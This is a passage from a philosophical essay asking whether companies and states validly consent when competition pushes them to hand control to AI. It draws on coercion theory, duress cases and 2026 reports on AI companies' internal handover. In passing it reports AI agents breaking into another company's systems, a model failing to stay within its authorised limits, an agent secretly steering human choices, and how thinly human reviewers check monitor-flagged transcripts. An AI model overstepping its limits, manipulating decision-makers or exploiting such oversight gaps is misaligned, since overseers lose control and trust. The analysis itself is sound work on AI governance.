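In both payoff tables from the first section, a company whose rival has handed over control does better to follow, but it would prefer that both had kept control. So each board agreed to hand over control rather than be overtaken, but neither agreed to it in preference to both companies keeping control. This holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so it doesn't depend on whether the boards' motives were purely defensive.

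A successionist who says that people chose AI therefore has to say what they chose it over. If every company and government acted as the two boards did, they would all have chosen AI control over defeat, but they would not all have chosen it over human control.

But this alone doesn't show that the boards' consent was invalid. When I buy a coffee, I agree to pay rather than go without it, but I don't agree to pay rather than get it for free. The café may still keep my money, because it didn't owe me free coffee. Likewise, the boards would have to show that whoever received control owed them a market in which both companies kept human managers.

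When a handover happens in stages, it is easy to lose track of which options were compared. Suppose a board first lets AI set prices and decide whom to hire, because it prefers that to falling behind with full human control. A year later it lets AI run everything, because it prefers that to falling behind with AI in charge of only prices and hiring. The board may still not have agreed to let AI run everything rather than keep full human control. Enoch suspects that agreeing to A rather than B, and to B rather than C, does not amount to agreeing to A rather than C, though it may put a person under rational pressure to accept A over C. The board's rivals have also changed between the two decisions, so even that pressure may be weak. If Enoch is right, a developer can't cite a series of small agreements as proof that the board agreed to the whole handover.

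Whether the board can complain to the recipient depends on what the recipient did. Suppose a small laboratory that has never encouraged anyone to race builds a system for managing research and sells it at a fair price to a board that is afraid of its rival. Like the innocent bodyguard, the laboratory and its system did not create the board's problem, and the board validly agreed to put the system in charge rather than face its rival without it.

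Now suppose a larger developer tells each of two boards that the other is about to hand over control, when neither has any such plan. Both panic and buy its system. This developer resembles a bodyguard who works with Badguy, or who is Badguy. Each board had a right not to have the developer frighten it into a handover, so the developer has to compare what happened with a market in which both companies kept control. Neither board agreed to give that up. (Whether real developers drive the race is a question about evidence.)

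Many developers might fall in between. Enoch mentions a bodyguard who isn't exactly working with Badguy, but who makes little effort to stop him because threats are good for business. He thinks the validity of consent may be a matter of degree in such cases. A developer that regrets the race in public, sells to both sides, and never supports an agreement to end it would be in much the same position.

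It also matters whether we treat the AI system or its developer as the recipient. If AI systems can't have duties, nobody has a right to anything from them, and an AI system would look as innocent as the bodyguard however it came to be in charge. Its innocence would prove very little, because the recipients whose conduct matters would be the people who own it, train it and profit from it. Similarly, if Badguy tells Goodguy to pay money into a bank account, we ask who owns the account. If the system does have duties, and understands why the board put it in charge, we can ask about its conduct too.

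### Whether the recipient must give control back

So far the bystander has not known about the threat. If he does know, Enoch thinks he should take the money to save Goodguy from a beating, look after it, and return it once Badguy is no longer dangerous. He owes Goodguy this help as long as it isn't a burden. Goodguy never agreed to let him keep the money for good, so it doesn't become his. Knowing about the threat makes no such difference for the bodyguard, because he is paid for a service he had no duty to provide for free.

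A recipient of control is in some ways like both of them. The company pays a fee for the system's work, and an innocent developer may keep it, as a bodyguard may keep his wages. But control is more like the keys to Goodguy's house, which the bodyguard needs while he is on duty and should hand back when Badguy leaves town. Each of our two boards said publicly that it would have kept human control if its rival had. A developer who read this could hardly claim to believe the boards meant to give up control for good.

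The other accounts support a similar duty if the pressure counts as coercion. Millum's man with the cash in his mattress has to return it because it never became his. On Bajaj and Tomlin's view, the recipient needed a compelling reason to act on the victim's consent. When the danger passes, the reason with a weight of 6 disappears, the duty with a weight of 4 remains, and the recipient has to stop. Enoch thinks even a bystander who took the money innocently should return it if Goodguy explains what happened that evening. He compares this to finding a stash of money and then learning whose it is.

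It is harder to say when the danger from a race has passed. Badguy can leave town, but each company is under pressure for as long as the other uses AI. A company that took back control alone would fall behind, so each company's developer can truthfully say that the danger isn't over. Each developer would be right to wait, and neither would ever have to return control unless both did so together.

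A single developer that supplies both companies doesn't have this excuse, because it could offer to return control to both boards on the same day, which would remove the pressure on each. In this respect it is like Kiener's tattooist, who can end the threat with a phone call. If the offer would cost the developer little, refusing to make it would undermine its claim that the boards still consent, though the refusal would be easier to defend if the offer would ruin the developer.

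Some things may also be impossible to return. Millum discusses a case where the man who received the $500 has innocently spent it by the time the woman asks for it. He doesn't think it is clear that the man must repay her. Both have a complaint against the thug, and they have to find a fair way to share the loss. An AI system that has run a company for five years may have closed laboratories and dismissed the people who knew how to run them. A duty to return control would then be worth very little unless it included some help in making that control usable again. Whether anyone could take control back in practice is a further question.

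If the board gets control back and the directors have come to like AI management, they can hand over control again once their rival is no longer pressuring them. That second agreement would be much better evidence of what they want. Successionists who are confident that people would freely choose AI should not mind giving them the chance. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, but if competition compelled the handover, the recipient may be obliged to make it reversible.

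### When nobody makes a threat

In each of the money cases, a man threatens to do something he has no right to do. Competition need not involve such a threat. *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (Kiener, 2019) describes a standard analysis on which a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to violate someone's rights or to withhold something they are owed. A rival that merely hands control to AI makes no such threat, so on this analysis it does not coerce its competitors.

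If that is all that happened, theories of coerced consent may not apply to the two boards. Dougherty thinks a legitimate penalty is morally like a disease, which people must take into account when they decide. For instance, a coach may cut a player from the team for refusing a steroid test, and a player who takes the test to avoid being cut has validly consented. Losing customers to a better competitor seems to be a legitimate penalty too. But Dougherty explicitly leaves aside the constraints that social structures place on people's decisions, so this does not settle the case of a market that penalizes every company for holding back.

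Enoch's account can go further because it requires a right but not a threat. He applies it to people who work in sweatshops because they would otherwise be unemployed. They consent to the work over unemployment, but not over life in a fairer economy. Whether a customer may rely on that consent depends partly on whether the workers have a right against that customer to a better system. The more the customer is working with the system, "the less you can hide behind their consent".

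A board could acquire a right of this kind without anyone threatening it. Suppose our two companies had signed a binding promise to keep human control, and one broke it. The other then hands control to a system from a developer that had no part in the breach. This second company had a right against its rival, but not against the developer, that both companies stay under human control. It therefore owes the developer its fee and can demand that its rival pay for the damage, just as Goodguy can sue Badguy for the cost of his bodyguard. Without a promise or some other source of such a right, the board can say it would have preferred different circumstances, but it can't claim that the recipient had a duty to provide them.

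Not every wrong in a race gives the boards this kind of complaint. If a rival's untested system endangers the public, the rival may be violating the public's rights without breaching any duty to its competitor. The people in danger could object that they never agreed to the handover, but the board that followed the rival might have no grounds to say its own consent was invalid.

The money cases fit some conflicts between states much better. A government that masses troops on a border and demands territory is making a wrongful threat. If its neighbour responds by putting an AI system from an uninvolved country in command of its defences, the neighbour is in almost the same position as Goodguy when he hires a bodyguard. If the supplier secretly encouraged the invasion to win the contract, it can't rely on the neighbour's consent. But two governments may each put AI in command only because each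 fears what the other might do. Unless one has threatened the other or broken a promise, neither is Badguy, and their position is closer to that of the two boards.

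## Whether competition leaves developers, firms and states a real choice

Whether a board had an acceptable alternative to handing over control depends on how much the company would lose by keeping people in charge. The board may also have a complaint against the developer that receives control, depending on who or what is causing that loss. The size and cause of the loss are questions of fact, and the answers differ for ordinary firms, companies that build AI, and states.

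### Why refusal could become ruinous

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an economy could come to disadvantage firms that keep people in charge, even if nobody planned it. In its account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because businesses and states need human workers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumers, who live mostly on their pay, account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI systems did the work, people would lose much of this influence, and a state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

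Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. A company whose managers check every decision would then fall behind, perhaps until it could no longer compete. Investors would favor firms that can grow by copying software over firms that have to train staff. People who expect AI to take over a profession would also have little reason to spend years learning it, so a board that wanted human managers might eventually find few good ones to hire.

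*Superintelligence Strategy* explains why stopping would also become harder. AI systems that begin by writing emails go on to run departments and supply chains, and people can keep up with them only by using more AI. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous disruption. A board that could have refused to adopt AI with little loss in the first year might face ruin if it refused in the fifth, partly because of the uses it approved in between.

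Both works use incentives to explain why a cautious firm would fall behind, but neither measures how far any firm has fallen behind. Their argument also depends on how good AI decisions are. As long as AI systems still make expensive mistakes, a firm that checks their work may do better than one that doesn't.

Even strong competitive pressure can leave a company with options. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Many people died as a result. The article concludes that companies under such pressure can't be trusted to regulate themselves, which seems right. But few people would conclude that Boeing had no choice. It could have disclosed the limitations and sold fewer aircraft.

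### Most ordinary firms can still refuse

Most American firms do not yet use AI. The share that do rose quickly, from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures given in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. If AI were already driving cautious firms out of business, we might expect more of the firms using it to profit from it.

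However, firms can be under pressure to adopt AI even if it does not raise their profits. Suppose every bakery in a town buys an oven that halves its fuel bill, and competition then forces them all to cut their prices by the amount saved. None of them earns more, but a bakery that kept its old oven would lose money on every loaf. Firms that refuse AI could lose money in the same way.

Using AI is also different from handing it control. A firm that drafts its letters with AI has not given up any decisions that matter here. So a director of an ordinary firm who said in 2026 that the market had forced her to put AI in charge would need evidence from her own industry, because the national figures don't show this.

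### What AI companies have handed over

The companies that build AI have gone much further than their customers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collected what these companies had disclosed about using AI in their own research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026). The paper treats doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions as separate tasks, because a company can hand over one and keep another.

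| | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Research work** | Write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems; lead 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier | Supervise and correct the work, and approve the results |
| **Review** | Monitor other AI systems and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week at Anthropic | Read about 50 of those transcripts |
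| **Decisions** | Propose experiments, and in one Anthropic project designed all of them | Set the main research directions; approve releases and other decisions with serious consequences |

At OpenAI, AI agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a human researcher works. Anthropic counts AI as "leading" a piece of work if it completes most of it from a general request, and says that AI does not yet work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measured. So people still mostly make the decisions that our two boards gave up, about which research to fund and what strategy to follow, at the companies closest to giving them up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes the general point that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a newspaper editor who no longer checks the spelling can still decide what goes on the front page.

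Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. If people read 50 of those, they see at most one in a million. That share looks alarming, but a bank's staff don't look at every card payment either, and catching the frauds matters more than checking every payment. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this by planting flaws among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They know of no public results from such a test of the human reviewers.

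Almost all of these numbers come from the companies, each using its own measures. A company may want to impress investors with how much its AI can do and reassure regulators about how much its staff still oversee, so the numbers could be biased in either direction. Outside checks have been limited. In the most extensive one so far, by the evaluation organisation METR, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Apollo Research also has an interest, since it tests companies' monitors and is calling for more outside examination.

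Even when a person formally makes a decision, it may not really be theirs. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. We can't tell from this figure how often they would have chosen it anyway. But if the agent's influence is large, a company could have people sign off on every decision and still hand most of them over to AI, like the president in the earlier case who relies on AI-written briefings.

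### The cost of the last human step

Pistillo and colleagues argue that each step people keep takes up a larger share of the total time as AI takes over the others. They draw on Amdahl's law, a computing principle that the slow parts of a process limit how much the whole can be sped up. In a research project with ten steps that must be done in order, a person might need ten days for each step and an AI system one.

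| Steps people still do | Days per project | Gain in speed from handing over one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 55 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 47% |
| 1 | 19 | 90% |
| 0 | 10 | – |

Each step handed to AI saves nine days, but that is a larger share of a 19-day project than of a 100-day one. A company that keeps only the last human step completes about 19 projects a year, while a fully automated rival completes 36. Anthropic reports that around 80 per cent of the time in sessions with its AI system Claude is spent waiting for a person. The pressure is greater if an early lead lasts, and Anthropic has written that a lead in AI could become durable once AI systems help to build their successors.

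This is the best evidence that competition could compel a handover inside AI companies, but it depends on what the human step involves. If the person in the second-to-last row spent one day on the step instead of ten, the project would take ten days, the same as with no human step. A quick signature adds almost no delay, but taking the time to understand what one is signing can add a lot, so competitive pressure may first turn careful review into rubber-stamping and only later remove the reviewer.

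How much a human decision slows a company also depends on how often it has to be made. Suppose a company's leaders take two days to decide whether to release a new model, and a new model is ready every three months. Deciding takes up about 2 per cent of the time. If AI sped up research so much that a model was ready every three weeks, the same two days would take up nearly 10 per cent. The big decisions that people have kept are therefore among those that cause the least delay for now, but they would take up a larger share of the time if research sped up.

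Computing power may limit progress more than human time does. Pistillo and colleagues also report that researchers think the most brilliant people in the world would probably make less progress than a leading company does today if they had a hundredth of its computing power. If experiments have to wait for chips, people can review results in the meantime without delaying anything.

### Companies that stopped

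Anthropic put something close to the two boards' excuse into writing in February 2026, when it revised its policy on developing dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious, so the change is good evidence that it felt pressure, but not that pausing would have ruined it.

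Within months, both leading companies had paused some of their training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused more of its work. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

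These pauses followed incidents or failed tests, so the companies may have had legal and commercial reasons to stop regardless of what their rivals did. Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of whether companies have a choice, because no safety incident caused it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The UA.News article also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better, according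 to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan.

None of this seems to have brought Anthropic close to ruin. In the same month, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, which UA.News calls the largest such sale in history. Investors already knew about the August pause, but the essay about the new delay came out eleven days after the shares began trading, so the sale isn't evidence of how investors judged that delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may well have lost part of its lead. But that is an ordinary business loss, and on Colburn's standard it falls far short of making the alternative unacceptable.

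A small company with little money might not survive a delay that a leading company could. The companies in front are therefore the best able to refuse, which is roughly the assumption behind Anthropic's February policy. This weakens a leader's claim that its rivals force it to race, because it can slow down a little and still be ahead. Companies behind the leader that make the same claim have to explain why finishing second or third would be unbearable.

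### Whether rivals followed

Rivals have copied measures that place little burden on them more readily than they have copied delays. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the access of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become, but it doesn't mention any offer to delay training.

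Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, the last on 18 November. These releases came before Amodei's announcement, so Google was not knowingly ignoring a pause. Anthropic did not stop when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra either. It introduced new versions of its leading models in November, before it paused general releases. So when one company held back, the others mostly carried on, as a company afraid of being overtaken would have predicted.

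Pausing the release of a model shows that a company can give up sales, but not that it can keep its own research under human control without falling behind competitors. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that did so could still use its best models internally, where the handover that Pistillo and colleagues describe is taking place.

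One of Anthropic's measures bears directly on handing control to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to improve the abilities of future models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) objects that two weeks is far too short. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 85 is not much help. If reaching a dangerous level of ability took six more generations of models, the two-week waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

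The objection is fair if the measure is supposed to make AI safe. The measure also bears on whether competition compels Anthropic, because the company will wait alone for only about a sixth to a quarter of the time that it says everyone should wait. A company in an assurance game would probably do the same, since it can manage a little restraint alone and would prefer much more if the others joined in. But a company that merely wanted to look responsible might also choose a short wait for itself and recommend a long one to everybody. The Straits Times reports that the wait could grow over time. If it grew while rivals refused to wait, the assurance game would become a more plausible explanation.

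### States

States face less certain losses than companies, but possibly much greater ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials might similarly accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

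Officials who would accept such a risk may reject second place only because they are fussy, like Colburn's champagne drinker. Whether second place would be unacceptable depends on what the winner could do with its lead. If superintelligence let one state disarm all the others, as *Superintelligence Strategy* warns it could, then falling behind might mean conquest. If superintelligence mainly brought the winner faster growth and more influence, most states could accept second place, as most do now.

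Rival states have also limited dangerous weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missiles and warheads while each still feared the other. One treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for AI systems. Private companies also lead the research, and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Even the nuclear agreements have been hard to maintain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

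*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that any voluntary halt would fail, because military leaders want the abilities it would forbid and each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret. The paper relies instead on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. These threats would be coercive, but they would press states to hold back, so a state that built superintelligence anyway could hardly claim that its rivals' threats had forced it to.

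### Who makes it a race

No one ordered the AI companies to race, and they create much of the pressure themselves, since each is responding largely to what a few others do. In a field of twenty-six firms, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would hardly be noticed, but when two or three companies lead, each is a large part of the reason the others give for hurrying.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. He admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but says it can also start a "race to the top". For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.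 If he is right, competition can also push companies toward restraint.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which encourages other companies to join both races. He notes, as Amodei concedes, that a company can also set a good example from second place. He also suspects that some job applicants praise a practice mainly to get hired. On his account, Anthropic's decision to compete for the lead helps cause the pressure it complains about.

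Investors and governments also contribute to the competitive pressure. The commentator Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares and told investors about a $30 trillion market. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology make money. This resembles Hale's point that people make the market's rules and can change them.

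The American government could slow the race but has so far chosen not to. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to protect American dominance. Each side's refusal gives the other a reason to refuse. Yet the American government has shown that it can restrict an AI company quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

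Some people oppose limits because they distrust whoever would set them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei's plan would let the largest companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. A small company can want to avoid a race and still fear a law written by its richest competitors. So not everyone who opposes limits is eager to hand over control, and those who support limits may benefit from them.

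Ordinary firms have less influence over the AI race than developers do. A furniture maker that adopts AI because its rivals have done so did not set the pace of AI research and could not have slowed it. If it were forced to hand over control, it could claim to be a victim of the race much more credibly than a leading developer could. It might also ask whether the developer that sold it the system had helped to create the danger. Anthropic could reply that it supports a law to slow the race, though not a full stop, which Amodei still calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

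### How much of the talk of a race is rhetoric

Someone who wants to keep building AI has an obvious reason to say that nobody can stop. One way to test the claim is to compare a proposed delay with the lead it would use up. Amodei estimates that American companies are in most cases no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a six-week delay would use about an eighth to a quarter of the lead, so the fear that China would win would not be an honest reason to reject it.

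If companies delayed each new generation of models by 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. A twelve-month lead with 60-day delays would last about six generations. These are rough estimates, since companies could do other useful work while they waited, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants to slow China down with chip controls. But they suggest that the race with China is a weak reason to refuse any delay at all and a better reason to refuse repeated delays without an agreement.

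The same people can exaggerate the race in one setting and play it down in another. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that companies were calling for a slower pace while raising money to build more capable systems, including $20 billion for xAI. This may be hypocrisy, but a company that really wanted everyone to slow down, and expected that they wouldn't, would do the same, so we can't determine the motive from fundraising alone.

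### What the companies say they would do if others slowed down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 267 were anonymous, perhaps because the signatories worried about their jobs. Pistillo and colleagues later counted 1,386 signatories. The statement came out about two months before Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, so the employees weren't simply repeating him. It is good evidence that many people inside these companies would welcome a slower pace, but it provides little evidence of what the companies would do, because most of the signatories don't run them.

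In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to how fast AI improves, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The only measure Anthropic committed to on its own was the use of outside evaluators. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic had similarly proposed in June that the leading laboratories jointly slow down or pause under strict conditions.

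The company claims here to be in an assurance game. Its leaders say they would rather slow down together with their rivals than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. If they are telling the truth, competition keeps them from the choice they prefer. Amodei also describes an obstacle that the companies did not create. He says some useful kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree.

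But as both payoff tables showed, a company gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it would hold back itself. A leading company may gain the most, since a joint slowdown could preserve its lead. Alberto reports that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. A company could also mean what it says today and change its mind when a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause, partly because of competition.

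Sacrifices that a company makes without waiting for others are better evidence of whether it has a choice. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not, and adds that circumstances have occasionally forced its decisions. The six-week delay counts in Anthropic's favour, because it gave up time when no rival had promised to do the same. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, so it is in tension with the February policy, and nobody can test it unless Anthropic comes to that belief.

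An enforceable agreement would be a better test than any statement, because a company that only pretended to want restraint would have to accept it or openly refuse. Amodei says only a law can make every company comply, and evaluators inside the companies could check whether they did. Until such an agreement is on offer, the directors of a leading developer can truthfully say that they are under pressure and that their rivals have given them reason to expect no restraint in return. They can't yet say that holding back would ruin them, because the companies that held back in 2026 are still in business and close to the leaders.

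## How courts and treaties treat agreements made under pressure

If one of the two boards regretted its handover and asked a court to cancel its contract with the developer, it would have to show more than that its rival had left it little choice. Judges have heard that argument from shareholders, travel agents and sea captains, and states have their own rules about treaties signed under pressure. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, but they show how institutions have responded when someone says afterwards that they had to agree.

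### Commercial pressure

English law lets a company cancel a contract for economic duress if the other party used illegitimate economic pressure to make it agree. Such a contract is voidable, meaning it stands unless the victim cancels it in time, whereas a void contract never had any effect.

The Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), an appeal from Hong Kong, shows how much pressure businesspeople must tolerate under the law. The Pao family sold a company that owned an unfinished 21-storey building to Fu Chip, an investment company that Lau Yiu Long and his brother controlled. The Paos took their payment in Fu Chip shares, valued at HK$2.50 each, and promised to keep 60 per cent of them until the end of April 1974. Lau promised to buy those shares back then at the same price. This protected the Paos if the price fell but gave Lau the profit if it rose. When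 the Paos realised this, they refused to complete the sale unless Lau replaced his promise with a plain guarantee against loss.

Lau could have sued, and he knew the Paos had no defence. But Fu Chip had just listed on the stock exchange and had already announced the purchase, and he feared investors would lose confidence if the deal fell through. He took legal advice, decided the guarantee carried little risk, and signed it. The market then crashed, and Fu Chip's shares fell to 36 cents. The Paos claimed the $2.14 shortfall on each of 2.52 million shares, about $5.4 million. Lau argued that he had signed under duress.

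Lau lost. The judges asked whether he had protested, had an alternative such as a good claim in court, had received independent advice, and had later tried to get out of the contract. Lau had lawyers and a good claim, had not protested when he signed, and had let the Paos go on relying on the guarantee while the price fell. The Privy Council found "commercial pressure, but no coercion". Yet the Paos had threatened to break a binding contract, which is more than a company does to its rival by adopting AI.

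By these tests, the two boards have a slightly better case than Lau because they could not have sued their rivals for handing over control, which broke no contract. Otherwise their case is much like his. They had time and could consult lawyers, and although they told journalists that they would rather have kept human control, they did not tell the developer that they were signing under protest.

The Privy Council described duress as a "coercion of the will". *The Travails of Duress*, an article in a maritime law journal, objects that this phrase "serves only to conceal a discretion". Someone who hands a robber her wallet has usually weighed her options and chosen sensibly, so she has exercised her will as much as Lau did. If the law treats them differently, it must be partly because of what the person applying the pressure did.

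Later judges have said so more openly. The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned a travel agent that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, which only one airline operated. Some agents, including Times Travel, said that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012, the airline cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement, both of which its contract allowed. Times Travel would otherwise have gone out of business, so it accepted new terms that gave up its claims. The airline had refused to let a Times Travel director take a draft away to show a lawyer.

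To prove economic duress, Times Travel had to show that the airline's pressure was illegitimate, that this pressure made it sign the agreement, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Nobody disputed the last two points, which together come close to what Olsaretti requires for a choice to be non-voluntary. All five judges still held Times Travel to the agreement because they did not think the airline's pressure was illegitimate.

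The judges disagreed about when a lawful threat amounts to duress. Lord Hodge, joined by three others, said that courts had set contracts aside for lawful threats in two kinds of case. In one, someone threatens to use what they know about a crime by the victim or a person close to the victim. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable, then forces the claimant to drop it. He thought that a monopolist may demand harsh terms as a condition of doing business, according to Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress*. Lord Burrows proposed a more exact test. The stronger party must have deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability, and it must be acting in bad faith, meaning that it does not really believe it is owed what it claims or that it has a defence to the claim it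 wants dropped. The airline's conduct was not duress under this test because it genuinely believed that it owed no commission.

Other countries may treat lawful threats differently. Garske, in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, writes that Australia's highest court has not yet decided whether a lawful threat can ever amount to duress. He compares the two British tests with a third, based on whether the pressure was disproportionate, and sides with Lord Hodge.

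A board that signed because it feared a rival would have a weak case for setting the contract aside under any version of English law described here, because the developer made no threat and the rival is not a party to the contract. Even a developer that got a company to depend on its system and then threatened to withdraw it unless the board ceded the final say might be within its rights, if the contract allowed withdrawal. Lord Burrows's test would hardly apply, because a developer can ask for control without claiming that it is already owed it. The board would have to persuade a court that the developer had used reprehensible means to weaken the board's position.

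### Rescue at sea

Courts have been much less willing to enforce hard bargains for rescuing ships. Under the law of salvage, volunteers who save a ship or its cargo from danger are entitled to a reward. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that this right rests on public policy and does not depend on anyone's consent. A court that throws out a salvage bargain can therefore still award the rescuer payment.

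In August 1849, the whaling ship *Richmond*, three years out from Long Island and nearly full of oil, ran onto rocks in fog near the Bering Strait. Her crew reached the shore, but winter was due within about three weeks, and the nearest safe port was in Hawaii, 5,000 miles away. Three other whalers, the *Elizabeth Frith*, the *Panama* and the *Junior*, soon arrived with room in their holds. The *Richmond*'s captain told his brother, who captained the first of them, to stop whaling and take what oil he wanted.

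The captain of the *Junior* said he would take some of the oil if the *Richmond*'s captain put it up for auction. The three rescuers held the auction the next day. The *Frith*'s captain bid a dollar a barrel, the other two captains bid 75 cents, and the *Richmond* itself sold for five dollars. No one paid any money. The three ships filled their holds with the oil and left, and the *Richmond*'s owners later sued the owners of the *Frith* and the *Panama* for the oil.

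The trial court upheld the sale in *Jones et al. v. The Richmond*, finding a case of extreme necessity in which the captain could bind the owners. An appeal court disagreed, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Post et al. v. Jones et al.*, decided in the term that began in December 1856, the judges held that the sale gave the buyers no valid title because there was no market, no money and no competition, and "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". They did not need to find that the captain was ill or that his brother had manipulated him.

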